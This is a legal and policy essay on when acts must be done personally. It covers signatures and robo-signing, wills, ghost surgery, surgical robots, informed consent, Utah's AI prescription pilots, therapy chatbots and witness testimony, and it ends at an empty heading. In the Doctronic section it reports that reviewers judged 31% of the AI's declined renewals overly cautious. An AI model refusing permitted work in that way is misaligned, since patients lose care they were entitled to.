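The common law has long let one person sign for another unless a statute requires otherwise, as in the 1886 decision about company documents. The difficulty is to keep readers from being misled about who acted. *Changes to Support Implementation of the United States Patent and Trademark Office* (2003), the patent office's proposal on electronic signatures, gives some examples. If Julie Smith is away, her colleague John may sign his own name "for" her, provided he gives his own registration number. His credentials then make the signature valid, and readers know whom to question. He may not sign as her, and a lawyer may not combine an inventor's name with his own in one signature.

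An autopen, a machine that traces a stored signature with a real pen, removes that information. Politicians and other busy people use it for letters and sometimes for more important documents. Suppose a governor reads a pardon, approves it, and tells an aide to run it through the autopen. The governor has made the decision. If the aide instead chooses whom to pardon and runs the machine without asking, nobody with the power to pardon has made a decision, but the page looks the same. A court would need evidence of the decision, such as an email or a note of the meeting, to tell the two cases apart.

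A rule against autopens would only partly solve the problem, because a governor can also sign a stack of pardons by hand without reading them. A handwritten signature is still useful because it shows that the governor was there and had the chance to refuse, but a dated record of what the governor read and approved would show more.

### A minute for each document

After the American housing crash, it emerged that employees of mortgage companies had signed foreclosure papers in bulk without reading the files. This became known as robo-signing, although people did the signing. Many of the papers were affidavits in which the employee swore to have personal knowledge of the borrower's debt. Courts relied on these affidavits when they let lenders take people's homes.

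Such a signature may vouch for very little. An employee who signs 10,000 documents in a month of 22 eight-hour days has about 63 seconds for each, with no time for lunch, phone calls or finding the next file.

A signer who spends 63 seconds on a foreclosure affidavit can write her name, which identifies her and binds the company if it has authorised her to sign. She might manage to compare one figure if the loan record is already on her screen. She can't read the loan agreement, trace the payments and establish who now owns the debt, so she can't truthfully swear to all that from personal knowledge. She also has hardly any time to make a deliberate decision to take someone's house.

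The employee swore to a review that never took place, so her affidavit was false in that respect even if its figures were correct. Many of the affidavits may have had correct figures, since each lender had records and most of the borrowers had probably missed payments. But the judge was relying on the review to catch the minority of files that were wrong, and had no way of telling that nobody had done it.

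### Wills and notaries

The law of wills takes almost the opposite approach. Under England's Wills Act 1837, someone else may sign a will for the person making it, in that person's presence and at their direction, which helps people who are too weak to hold a pen. The Act requires two witnesses, who must be present together when the person making the will signs it or acknowledges the signature. The witnesses need not read the will. They vouch only that this person signed or adopted the document in front of them.

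A will takes effect only after the person who could best explain it has died. Witnesses can say whether the signer seemed to understand what was happening and whether anyone was pressuring them. Their presence also makes the signing a formal occasion, so that nobody makes a will on an angry impulse.

During the pandemic, England and Wales let witnesses watch a will being signed by live video. The change covered wills made between the end of January 2020 and the end of January 2024, and the government advised people to use video only as a last resort. The paper still had to travel to the witnesses, who then signed it on camera. If the person making the will died while it was in the post, the will was invalid. That risk came as much from requiring everyone to sign the same document as from the distance between them.

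An American notary confirms who is signing and that they are doing so willingly, but does not vouch for what the document says. For most of the profession's history, the signer had to appear before the notary in person. In 2011, Virginia passed the first state law allowing notaries to work by live video, and most states now permit it. Software examines the signer's identity document, and the signer often has to answer questions that a stranger would struggle with, such as one about a previous address. The notary keeps a recording of the session.

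Remote notarisation is probably better for identifying people than a glance at a driving licence across a desk, and a recording is certainly better evidence than a line in the notary's register. But pressure is harder to detect, because the notary sees only what the camera shows, and a relative can stand behind the laptop. Impostors can also use convincing AI-generated video, which they couldn't do in person. Many states have adopted remote notarisation, which shows that legislators found it acceptable, though a comparison of fraud rates would be stronger evidence. Its adoption still suggests that meeting in person was mostly a way to establish identity, and that other methods can replace it. The case for meeting in person is strongest when the signer is frail and someone nearby stands to gain.

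### If AI does the checking and a person signs

Suppose a lawyer has an AI system check every citation in a brief, and the system makes fewer mistakes than a careful associate. She reads the argument but not the cases, and signs. Her signature still identifies her, and she and her firm still face penalties if the brief is false. It is less clear whether she has made the reasonable inquiry that Rule 11 requires. The patent office would say she has not, but it issued its guidance in April 2024 and supported it with cases of lawyers whose AI tools had invented citations. Rule 11 already allows a lawyer to rely on another lawyer in some circumstances. If relying on a well-tested system became equally safe, courts could find it reasonable without any amendment to the rule.

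When a certificate describes what the signer personally did, accurate work is not enough to make it true. If a patent attorney certifies that she reviewed 200 references, but a machine reviewed them for her, the certificate is false even if the machine made no mistakes. An engineer's claim that he had responsible charge of a design is also false if he first saw the design when it was finished. Either the signer has to do what the certificate describes, or someone has to rewrite the certificate.

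As the chief executive's certificate suggests, a mortgage company could have an employee swear that a named system had compared each affidavit with the loan records, that she had tested it on a sample of files, and that she had read every case it flagged as doubtful. She could truthfully sign 10,000 such statements. A judge would learn more from them than from a false claim of personal knowledge, and could ask how large the sample was. The court would lose a person's check of each file, which matters only if the person would have caught something the machine missed. That loss may be smaller than it sounds, because people who approve machine output all day tend to stop scrutinising it.

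A signature can also record a decision, which takes no expertise in checking. A lawyer has to decide whether to file a lawsuit, and a governor whether to grant a pardon. Each can rely on a machine's research and still make the choice, as long as they consider it before signing and are free to refuse.

### If the system signs

A machine's digital signature can show which system produced a document and whether anyone has altered it since. Unlike an engineer's seal, it is hard to forge.

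Binding someone does not require a human signature either. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, two computer programs can form a contract that binds the companies using them, even if no human knew of or reviewed the terms. A professional certificate also needs someone whom a regulator can punish, as the patent office found with foreign applicants, and a system has no licence or savings to lose. That is a good reason to require a registered person to take responsibility for the system, but a weaker reason to make that person sign each document, since a regulator can discipline the registered operator of a system as easily as the signer of a form.

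A system can also report its own checks, often in more detail than a person would. Its log might show which 200 references it read, in what order, and which passages it compared. For a court or an examiner, that could be better evidence of a check than a signature typed between two slashes. They would need some assurance that the log is accurate, and testing the system would provide more of it than a signature from somebody who had not read the log.

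Wills are harder to delegate to a machine. A system with access to a woman's letters and details of her family and finances might correctly predict, nine times in ten, how people like her will divide their estates. It could draft her will and, if the Act were suitably amended, might even apply her signature at her direction. But if it signed without asking her, the document would be a forecast of her wishes. She would have good reason to object even if the forecast was right, because until she signs she can still change her mind about what to leave her son.

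## Which medical acts must a clinician do personally?

A surgical consent form records the patient's own decision, which for many patients includes who will operate. In May 1977 Thomas Perna signed a form at a New Jersey hospital authorising Dr Pirozzi, a urologist who had treated him before, to remove his kidney stones with the help of unnamed assistants. Perna said he had asked for Pirozzi specifically, and none of the doctors directly contradicted him. But Pirozzi belonged to a group practice whose members shared their patients and usually decided just before an operation who would do it. Pirozzi was off duty that day, and two of his colleagues operated, unaware that the form named only him. Perna learned that they had done the surgery when he returned to hospital with complications in June.

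### The wrong surgeon

American lawyers and doctors call this "ghost surgery". LSU Law's *Ghost Surgery* points out that it is possible because surgical patients are voluntarily unconscious and can't see who is operating.

Perna sued all three doctors. A panel that screened malpractice claims found nothing wrong with the diagnosis, the treatment or the operation. The jury asked the judge whether there could be malpractice if one doctor had the patient's consent and another operated to the usual standard, and then found for the doctors. In *Perna v. Pirozzi* (1983), the Supreme Court of New Jersey ordered a new trial because the trial judge had mishandled evidence about the panel, and set out the law that should apply. A surgeon who operates without the patient's consent commits battery, which is touching someone without permission, and such an operation is battery "even if performed skillfully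 and to the benefit of the patient". The patient can recover a token sum without proving injury, and a jury may add compensation for the distress of finding out later.

Pirozzi had not touched the patient, so the claim against him was for malpractice, based on his failure to perform the operation as he had agreed. The court considered an operation by the wrong surgeon no different from an operation on the wrong part of the body.

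This reason for personal performance rests on the patient's choice, so it holds even if a machine performs as well as a clinician. A hospital that replaced Pirozzi with a robot without telling Perna would have wronged him in the same way, even if the robot had a better record. But the court also said that patients may agree to let any member of a group operate, or a resident (a qualified doctor still training in a specialty). On that reasoning, a patient could also agree to a machine, and would then have a complaint if Pirozzi operated instead. *Perna* therefore lets patients refuse a substitute but does not reserve surgery to humans.

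Most patients probably choose a surgeon largely for skill. If machines became as skilled as surgeons, many patients would stop minding who or what operated, and hospitals could easily get their consent. Some would still want the doctor they had met, and the rule protects them without requiring them to explain why.

The court also reproduced a 1982 opinion of the American Medical Association on who counts as the operating surgeon. Under that opinion, if a surgeon merely assists while a resident operates, the resident is the operating surgeon, and a patient who doesn't know this has had ghost surgery. This reasoning fits robots rather well. A surgeon who stands by while a robot operates, ready to step in, is assisting. A consent form that named her as the operator would mislead the patient, even if she watched closely.

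### Two operations at once

Teaching hospitals depend on residents doing parts of operations. The College of Surgeons requires the senior surgeon to be there for the critical parts. Medicare, the US federal insurance programme that mainly covers older people, has a similar rule as a condition of payment, so the patient can't waive it. A surgeon may still run two operating rooms at once, as long as the critical parts don't coincide.

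*Ethics in the operating room*, a systematic review, collects the arguments for and against this practice, known as overlapping surgery. Defenders argue that hospitals can perform more operations with the same rooms and staff, that more patients can be treated by a leading surgeon, and that residents need to practice advanced work under supervision. Critics worry about inexperienced surgeons, complications, and a lead surgeon distracted by the other operation.

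*Association of Overlapping Surgery With Perioperative Outcomes* (2019), published in the medical journal JAMA, is the largest test of whether overlapping surgery is safe. It reviewed the records of 66,430 knee and hip replacements, spine operations, heart bypasses and craniotomies (operations that open the skull) at eight medical centres. In 8,224 of them, the lead surgeon's schedule overlapped with another operation. According to Mathias (2019), in *Association of overlapping surgery with outcomes*, 1.9% of patients died in hospital after overlapping operations and 1.6% after the others. Complications followed 12.8% and 11.8% of operations respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the overlapping operations took longer, averaging 204 minutes against 173.

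The result was less reassuring for high-risk patients, whose age or illness already made death or complications more likely. Of these patients, 5.8% died after overlapping operations and 4.7% after the others. If overlap caused the whole difference, there would be about one extra death in every 83 to 91 overlapping operations, depending on rounding. Harvard University (2019) reported a larger gap for heart bypass patients, of whom 4% died after overlapping operations and 2.2% after the others.

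There are reasons not to rely too heavily on these subgroup figures. Surgeons and hospitals decided which operations would overlap, so the two groups of patients may have differed in ways the records don't show. The confidence interval for the high-risk patients ran from 0.1 to 2.2 percentage points, which barely excludes zero, and *Association of Overlapping Surgery With Perioperative Outcomes* ends by calling for more research on particular groups of patients. Still, the lead surgeon's absence is unlikely to matter equally in a routine knee operation and an operation on a failing heart.

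The study can't show what would happen if the lead surgeon also missed the critical parts of an operation, because surgeons who followed the rules were present for them. Its figures are evidence about how much of an operation requires the most experienced person's skill. If a machine could supply that skill, the safety case for the senior surgeon's presence would weaken, first for the low-risk patients in whom overlap made little measurable difference. Patients would still have to be told and give their permission, even if the death rate were low.

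### Surgeons at a distance, and robots alone

In September 2001 the French surgeon Jacques Marescaux removed the gallbladder of a woman in Strasbourg while sitting at a console in New York. A robot's arms repeated his movements as he worked the controls. He performed the operation personally, although he was not in the room with her. Because Marescaux himself operated, a patient who had insisted on him would have had no claim under *Perna*.

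Other surgeons stood by in Strasbourg in case the connection failed. Someone has to be near enough to stop a bleed, but it needn't be the person operating. The argument for having a surgeon in the room is therefore about emergencies, and a local colleague can meet that need. The same argument would apply if an autonomous robot operated, and the surgeon in the room would then be present without performing anything.

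Autonomous robots have begun to do parts of operations. In 2025 a team led by Johns Hopkins University published results for SRT-H, a system trained on human demonstrations. One part of it chooses the next step and describes it in ordinary language, and another turns that instruction into movements of the robot's arms. The researchers tested it on eight pig gallbladders outside the body, and in all eight it clipped and cut the duct and the artery, the delicate stage of removing a gallbladder, without human intervention.

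Eight successes in eight attempts is a striking result, but it is weak evidence that the robot would be safe for patients. By the usual statistical standard, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 31%. The test was also easier than surgery on a living patient, because a gallbladder on a bench doesn't bleed or move with breathing. In December 2025 the Chinese company MicroPort MedBot reported that its robot had operated on a live pig. That is a harder test, but a single operation reported by the manufacturer is almost no evidence of how often the robot would fail.

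None of this evidence comes from human patients, so the assumption of equal performance is much more speculative for whole operations than for answering a judge's questions. But machines have cut people within narrow limits for decades. Since the 1990s, some robots have milled the thigh bone for hip replacements, following a plan the surgeon approved beforehand. In laser eye surgery, a computer directs the pulses and tracks the eye's movements faster than any surgeon could by hand. Patients accept these practices, and the profession doesn't regard them as a breach of the surgeon's duty to operate, so neither seems to hold that a human must make every cut.

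In those cases, the surgeon chooses what to cut and stays ready to stop. A robot that removed gallbladders on its own would have to make such choices during the operation, when it found an artery in an unusual place or bleeding that it couldn't control. Until it handles such problems as well as a surgeon does, there is a strong reason to require a surgeon who can take over. That surgeon would also need enough practice to do this well, and may not get it if the robot does all the routine work. Endoscopists who worked with AI seem to have lost some of their skill at working without it.

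If a robot could handle emergencies as well as a surgeon, skill would no longer be a reason to require a surgeon to operate in person. Patients could still refuse the robot, and they would still need somebody to talk to about whether to have the operation.

### Explaining the risks

In November 2007 Megan Shinal had a 20-minute consultation with a Pennsylvania neurosurgeon, Steven Toms. A benign brain tumour had grown back and was threatening her eyesight and her carotid artery, which supplies blood to the brain. According to Toms, whose account is reported in *Delegation of Physician Responsibility in Obtaining Informed Consent* (2018), they discussed two approaches. Removing part of the tumour was safer in the short term, but the tumour would probably return. Removing all of it offered the best chance of long-term survival. Shinal told him that she "wanted to be there for her child", and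 he took this to mean that he should remove the whole tumour if the risk looked reasonable during surgery.

She agreed to surgery that day without settling on an approach. She later asked Toms's physician assistant, a licensed clinician who works with a doctor, about scarring, radiation and the incision. In January she met the assistant at the clinic and signed the consent form. During the operation Toms perforated her carotid artery, and she suffered a stroke, brain injury and partial blindness. She testified that she remembered hearing only about the risks of coma and death, and that she would have chosen the safer operation if she had known about it.

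In *Shinal v. Toms* (2017), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court ruled by four votes to three that a doctor can't delegate the duty to give a patient the information needed for informed consent. The trial judge had told the jury that it could consider anything the doctor's qualified assistants had told the patient, and the jury found for the doctor, so the Supreme Court ordered a new trial. It reasoned mainly that doctors have the training, and the knowledge of the patient's history, to explain the risks in that patient's case, and that without "direct dialogue and a two-way exchange" they can't be confident that the patient has understood.

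The majority found support in Toms's own testimony. His defence was that the information mattered, not who gave it. But on the stand he called consent a compact in which a patient trusts him with her life, and insisted that he couldn't leave it to an assistant: "I have to hear it, I have to know it."

Justice Baer, dissenting, thought that a doctor could hand over the task of obtaining consent while remaining liable if it was done badly. Essex council owed the same kind of duty in the swimming case. The majority had turned the doctor's duty into a requirement to obtain consent personally.

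Shinal's case illustrates the majority's second reason rather awkwardly. She and Toms spoke directly about the most important choice in the operation, but came away with different ideas of what she wanted. A longer talk might have helped, but so might an assistant who asked her to explain the two approaches in her own words and told Toms if she couldn't.

Four years later the state legislature sided with the dissent. The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Act 61* (2021) keeps the duty on the physician but provides that it "may be fulfilled by a physician or by a qualified practitioner". Qualified practitioners include physician assistants, nurse practitioners, midwives, some registered nurses, residents and other doctors. They must know the patient's condition and the procedure, and work with the physician or under the physician's direction. But if a patient asks the physician to answer a question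 or obtain the consent, the physician must do it. The Act took effect immediately and applied to lawsuits already in progress.

The majority's two reasons were easy to set aside once lawmakers thought that other trained people could do the explaining, because both treated a personal explanation as a means of helping the patient understand. An assistant can learn the risks and check whether a patient has followed. Lawmakers kept the patient's choice of person, but it applies only if the patient asks. The Act doesn't prove that the majority was wrong about how patients come to understand, since a legislature can reverse a court for many reasons, including pressure from hospitals that find a rule expensive.

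An AI system can't be a qualified practitioner under the Act, since everyone on the list is a licensed human. AI systems are also still largely untested in live consent conversations, and the better-known studies tested only documents. In 2023 Decker and colleagues reported in *JAMA Network Open* that a chatbot's written accounts of the risks, benefits and alternatives of common operations were easier to read than surgeons' accounts and scored higher for completeness and accuracy. Models have improved a great deal since, and a system that can talk for two hours in the patient's own language has an obvious advantage over a 20-minute appointment. But the quality of a written account doesn't show whether patients understand it. A proper trial would randomly assign patients to a surgeon or an AI system, then test what they remembered and whether their choice matched their priorities.

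It should also test whether the surgeon understands what the patient wants. Shinal was unconscious when Toms reached her carotid artery, so he had to act on what he believed she wanted. This is a reason for the surgeon to hear from the patient directly, although a recording or a good summary might do nearly as well. Some of the patient's questions are harder to delegate. If Shinal had asked, "Will you stop if the tumour is stuck to the artery?", an accurate prediction of what Toms would do would have helped her somewhat. A promise from Toms would have helped more, because she could have relied on it and held him to it. Only Toms, or someone he had authorised, could have made that promise, just as only Huffman could authorise his lawyer to give up a claim.

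Under the equal-performance assumption, a machine can take over most of the explaining. But as long as a surgeon is operating, he still has to settle with the patient what he will and won't do. That could take five minutes at the end of the machine's conversation with the patient.

### Renewing a prescription

Perrone (2026) explains in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that state and federal laws reserve prescribing to licensed professionals. But a Utah programme lets officials temporarily suspend some rules for AI companies. In October 2025 the state signed a 12-month agreement with Doctronic, whose chatbot has been renewing prescriptions since January 2026.

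The Doctronic chatbot can renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs for long-term conditions, for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. Patients prove their identity and photograph the label on their current medicine. The chatbot checks the prescription against a national database, then asks what the drug is for, whether it's working, and what else the patient takes. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), it must pass complicated or contradictory cases to a doctor, and patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor's review at any time.

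Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot in Utah is designed to reduce doctors' involvement in three phases. In the first, a licensed physician approves every renewal before the pharmacy sees it. In the second, physicians would review prescriptions soon after the system issues them, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* puts the share to be reviewed at 10%. In the third, they would check only a random sample. Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in the first phase.

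The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) makes the company fully responsible for running the system and lets patients who are harmed keep every legal remedy they had before. The licensing division agreed not to act against Doctronic for letting the AI authorise renewals, or against clinicians who rely on the system "solely by being the named prescriber" and never deal with the patient. So a renewal can carry a doctor's name even if the doctor did nothing else. In the first phase, the name at least shows that the renewal was reviewed. By the third, for most renewals, it would show about as much as a robo-signer's signature did, though the state would know this and has agreed to it.

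Results from the first five months, reported by Fierce Healthcare, look fairly good. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a reviewer wanted more information, a second physician looked at the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two thought the renewal was appropriate. When the AI declined to renew on clinical grounds and passed the case on, reviewers agreed 69% of the time and called the other 31% overly cautious. According to slides from the State of Utah, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, which is a fairer standard than perfect agreement. The state has removed one drug from the list.

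The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, so the state has begun an independent evaluation. The reviewers also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the chatbot failed to ask about a symptom, the reviewer would probably not have known about it either, and the two would have agreed. To find such omissions, a separate clinician would have to interview some of the same patients from scratch. At about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit yet. It did record some weaknesses that testers had found by deliberately trying to misuse the system.

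Doctors objected early. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that medicine "isn't just about arriving at an answer" but also about judgment, context and accountability. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter complaining that they had learned of the agreement only afterwards. They wanted the state to suspend the pilot, because drugs that patients have taken for years can still cause side effects or interact with new ones. The state refused, saying that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That answers the objection to the first phase but not to the third, the only phase that would save doctors time.

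The board's objection is about skill, so good enough results could answer it. Whyte's "context" may also include things that a doctor who knows the patient would notice and a stranger would miss. But renewals don't usually work this way. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) observes that a covering clinician often approves ordinary renewals with little individual review. Doctronic had an interest in making the same argument in its proposal, but many people who have asked a busy clinic for a repeat prescription will recognise the description. If the doctor who signs has never met the patient, a rule that reserves renewals to doctors isn't protecting a relationship between them.

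Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, isn't opposed to AI prescribing, but he told Perrone that Utah had in effect given "something that is not human a medical license". He thinks such a system should meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors, who train and sit exams for years. His essay *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026) calls the state's approach a flawed playbook. He wants proof of competence before the licence is granted instead of during it. Since this assumes a machine could provide that proof, he is objecting to Utah's procedure and gives no lasting reason to require a human.

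In October 2026 Utah approved a harder test, in which an AI system from Nolla Health may write first prescriptions for acne, as Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. Patients pay from $4.99 a month. The pilot lasts a year and covers only mild to moderate acne. The plan has three stages of physician review, much like Doctronic's, although TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026) announced it as prescribing "without direct human oversight". ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) also lists a pilot for pelvic floor therapy plans among those announced the same day.

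A first prescription differs from a renewal because no clinician has already decided that the patient needs the drug. When Doctronic renews a blood pressure tablet, it relies on a doctor's diagnosis and on months in which the patient took the tablet without serious harm. Nolla's system has to decide for itself whether a patient's spots are acne. That takes more skill than a renewal, but skill is the reason for involving a doctor in both cases, and few people with acne want a lasting relationship with the person who prescribes their cream.

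### Therapy by chatbot

Psychotherapy is different because the conversation is most of the treatment. In August 2025 Illinois enacted the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. They may use AI for administrative tasks such as scheduling and, with the client's consent, for some supporting work such as keeping notes of recorded sessions. They may not let it make therapeutic decisions on its own or communicate with clients as a therapist would. They must review and approve any treatment plan that AI drafts. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000.

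The Act does not cover religious counselling, peer support or self-help materials. A priest or a fellow recovering alcoholic can therefore listen to someone's troubles without a licence, and in practice so can a general-purpose chatbot that nobody markets as a therapist. The Act restricts who may offer something as therapy, much as other laws restrict who may call themselves a doctor, but it does far less to control whom or what people confide in.

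Utah chose lighter rules for mental health chatbots. A 2025 law requires them to tell users that they are not human and restricts what companies may do with users' data. The state has also approved a second pilot for renewing prescriptions, with Legion Health. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's summary of the terms, the system must hand over to a human if a patient asks for one or shows signs of being suicidal, and the company stays liable for harm. Utah's agreements also require companies to report their results, so the pilots can produce evidence of how well the systems perform, which a ban like Illinois's cannot.

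In a trial published in 2025, Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College randomly assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders either to a chatbot called Therabot or to a waiting list. After four weeks, the Therabot users had improved considerably more. They also rated their bond with the program about as highly as patients typically rate their bond with a human therapist. But it is easier to do better than a waiting list than to match a therapist, and staff monitored the conversations and could intervene. The trial shows that a chatbot can help people, but not whether it helps them as much as a good therapist would.

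If it did, the competence argument for a licence would be a reason to license or test the system. A therapist can also act in an emergency, by calling a relative or arranging a hospital admission. A chatbot could alert someone on duty to do the same, which is roughly what Utah requires of Legion Health.

The relationship itself is harder to assess. If a good bond matters because it helps people recover, the Therabot ratings suggest that a machine can supply enough of one. Some clients want something else from therapy, which is for another person to know the worst about them and still turn up the following week. No improvement in a chatbot's results would give them that. (Whether a machine's attention is worth less in itself is a larger question than therapy alone can settle.)

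But this is a reason to make sure that such clients can see a human, whereas Illinois has banned therapy by machine for everyone. A man who would rather tell a machine about his drinking because he is too ashamed to tell a person has chosen who treats him, as Perna did when he asked for Pirozzi. If the machine performs as well as a therapist, it is difficult to see why the law should respect Perna's choice and not this man's. The best answer is probably that insurers might stop paying for therapists if they could meet their obligations with a chatbot that costs almost nothing, and then clients who wanted a person would have a choice only if they could afford one.

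## Why must a witness testify personally?

Perna could have agreed to let another surgeon operate, but a witness has less freedom to send someone in her place. Suppose Ruth sees a van run a red light and hit a cyclist. She hates speaking in public, so she tells her brother everything, and he offers to testify for her. He is calmer and describes things better, but the van driver can usually insist on questioning Ruth herself, and then the court won't accept her brother. If both sides trusted Ruth's account, they could agree to have someone read it out.

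### What the court wants from Ruth

Under the US Federal Rules of Evidence, an ordinary witness may testify only from personal knowledge, meaning roughly what she saw, heard or otherwise experienced. If she sent her brother to testify in her place, he would know only what she had told him. If she had never mentioned how long a traffic light had been red, he couldn't say, however carefully he prepared. The main exception is expert witnesses, who may give opinions on events they didn't see because the court needs their training to understand the evidence.

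A witness must also swear or affirm that she will tell the truth. Lying under oath about something important is perjury, which carries up to five years in prison under federal law. The threat may deter liars, but it doesn't prevent honest mistakes, such as Ruth remembering an amber light as red.

Cross-examination, questioning by the other side's lawyer, can expose mistakes as well as lies. Ruth may have misperceived the crash, forgotten part of it, described it in misleading words, or lied about it. The driver's lawyer can ask whether the sun was in her eyes, what she means by "fast", and whether she knows the cyclist, while the judge or jury watches how she answers.

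The hearsay rule follows from all this. It generally bars a party from using a statement made outside the hearing as proof of what the statement asserts. If the brother testifies that "Ruth told me it was red", the court is relying on Ruth's eyesight, but she has taken no oath and nobody can ask her about the sun. The rule has many exceptions, mostly for statements that lawmakers think trustworthy for some other reason, such as routine business records.

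Federal rulemakers seem to value cross-examination more than the oath. Suppose Ruth tells a police officer that the light was red, then testifies that it was green. Federal juries could traditionally use her first statement as a reason to doubt her, but not as proof that the light was red, unless she had made it under oath at an earlier proceeding. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Committee Meeting Minutes* (2025) describe an amendment, planned for December 2026, that would make such earlier statements admissible as proof for every witness who testifies. Ruth wasn't under oath when she spoke to the officer, but a lawyer can question her about that statement when she testifies.

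### The right to confront a witness

The Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution gives criminal defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them. In *Maryland v. Craig* (1990), the Supreme Court decided whether the defendant and the witness must be in the same room. Prosecutors accused Sandra Craig, who ran a kindergarten, of sexually abusing a six-year-old pupil. The girl testified in a separate room with the lawyers for both sides, while Craig, the judge and the jury watched on a screen.

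By five votes to four, the Court allowed this if the trial judge found that Craig's presence would distress the particular child too much for her to communicate. The majority reasoned that the arrangement kept the oath, the cross-examination and the jury's view of the witness. Justice Scalia, dissenting, thought that the Constitution guaranteed a face-to-face meeting, and that judges could not replace it with a procedure they considered equally reliable. Facing the accused may well make it harder to lie about him, which is an old argument for requiring it, but it can also silence a frightened child who is telling the truth.

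### How well can people spot a liar?

The majority in *Craig* gave some weight to the jury's chance to observe the girl's demeanour, meaning her expression, voice and manner. Appeal courts also defer to trial judges partly because those judges saw the witnesses. Research gives little support to this reliance on demeanour.

In 2006 the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined studies in which 24,483 people had judged whether speakers were lying. They were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and recognised 47% of the lies and 61% of the truths. Police officers and other professionals did no better than anyone else. If half of all witnesses lied, an average juror's judgment that a witness was lying would raise the probability that she was from 50% to only about 55%.

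Many of these studies used short recordings of students with little at stake, whereas jurors at a trial have more time to judge a witness, and a witness who lies has more to lose. But Bond and DePaulo also found that people who were anxious to be believed looked more deceptive, so an honest witness in a serious case may look like a liar.

The face may be the least useful part of demeanour for detecting lies. People who could only see a speaker were worse at detecting lies than people who could hear one. Some judges have ordered Muslim women to remove face veils before testifying, so Amy-May Leach and colleagues tested whether veils make lies harder to detect. Their 2016 study found that observers detected lies better when witnesses wore veils, perhaps because the observers paid more attention to the words.

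Good questioning seems to help people detect lies much more than watching does. In another 2006 study, Maria Hartwig and colleagues taught some police trainees an old cross-examiners' technique, holding back their evidence until a mock suspect had committed himself to a story. These trainees judged correctly 85% of the time, compared with 56% for untrained ones. This was only one experiment, and the interviewers had solid evidence to hold back, which trial lawyers often lack. Still, it suggests that jurors learn more by comparing a witness's story with known facts than by watching how she behaves. Demeanour is therefore a weak reason to require witnesses to appear in person. Cross-examination is a much better reason to require them to answer questions, but they can do that by video.

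### Why can't another analyst testify?

In *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), prosecutors played the jury a recording of the defendant's wife telling the police about a stabbing. A state law on marriage kept her from testifying. Under earlier cases, a judge could admit such a statement if it seemed reliable. The Supreme Court ended that practice for "testimonial" statements, which are roughly those people make to the authorities as evidence for a prosecution. The jury may hear one only if the defendant can cross-examine the speaker at trial, or had the chance to before the speaker became unavailable.

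Scalia, now writing for the majority, thought that skipping confrontation because testimony is obviously reliable was "akin to dispensing with jury trial because a defendant is obviously guilty". If he is right, a substitute for confrontation isn't good enough even if it is equally reliable. The defendant has a right to test the evidence, and a judge can't exercise that right for him by finding the evidence reliable.

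The Court extended this requirement to laboratory analysts in *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009). Prosecutors had proved that a powder was cocaine by giving the jury sworn certificates from the state's analysts. Massachusetts argued that analysts report neutral scientific results and have little to add in person. Five of the nine justices disagreed, partly because an analyst can be careless or dishonest.

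A scandal in the same state soon showed that they were right about analysts but perhaps too hopeful about cross-examination. Annie Dookhan, a chemist at a state laboratory, had reported results for drug samples she had not tested, and courts eventually dismissed more than 21,000 cases. She had testified in many trials, and no lawyer had caught her. Retesting a random selection of her samples would probably have been a better check than cross-examination.

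In *Bullcoming v. New Mexico* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled that a colleague from the same laboratory could not testify in place of the analyst who had measured a driver's blood alcohol. Prosecutors had called the colleague because the analyst was on unpaid leave. He knew the equipment and might be able to answer questions about the method, but he had not seen the test. The Court reasoned that he could not say what the analyst had done with that sample or explain why the analyst was on leave.

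In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), a substitute expert read an absent analyst's notes on seized drugs and then gave what he called his own opinion. The Supreme Court pointed out that his opinion had value only if her notes were true. It left the state's courts to decide whether the notes were testimonial, in which case the defendant had a right to question her. Lower courts have since split on whether an expert may rely on an absent analyst's report at all, according to Furman's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026), written by the federal judge who chairs that committee. Most appear to have decided that an expert may not.

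Both substitutes were competent analysts. If enough of the sample was left, each could have tested it himself and testified about his own test. Any competent analyst can therefore testify, but only about work he has done.

A machine that has only another machine's printed result is in the same position as the colleague from New Mexico. But a machine can keep a complete log, and anyone with the raw data can run its analysis again, which isn't possible with a chemist's past actions.

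Under current law, a defendant may have fewer rights against a machine than against a human witness, because the hearsay and confrontation rules cover statements by people. In a case decided by a federal appeals court in 2015, border agents had arrested a man who said he was in Mexico at the time. Google Earth had automatically marked the place of arrest on the American side of the border. The court held that the marker was not hearsay, because no person had made a statement. On that reasoning, if a laboratory replaced its chemist with a robot, the defendant would lose a witness they had a right to question.

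### Questioning a machine

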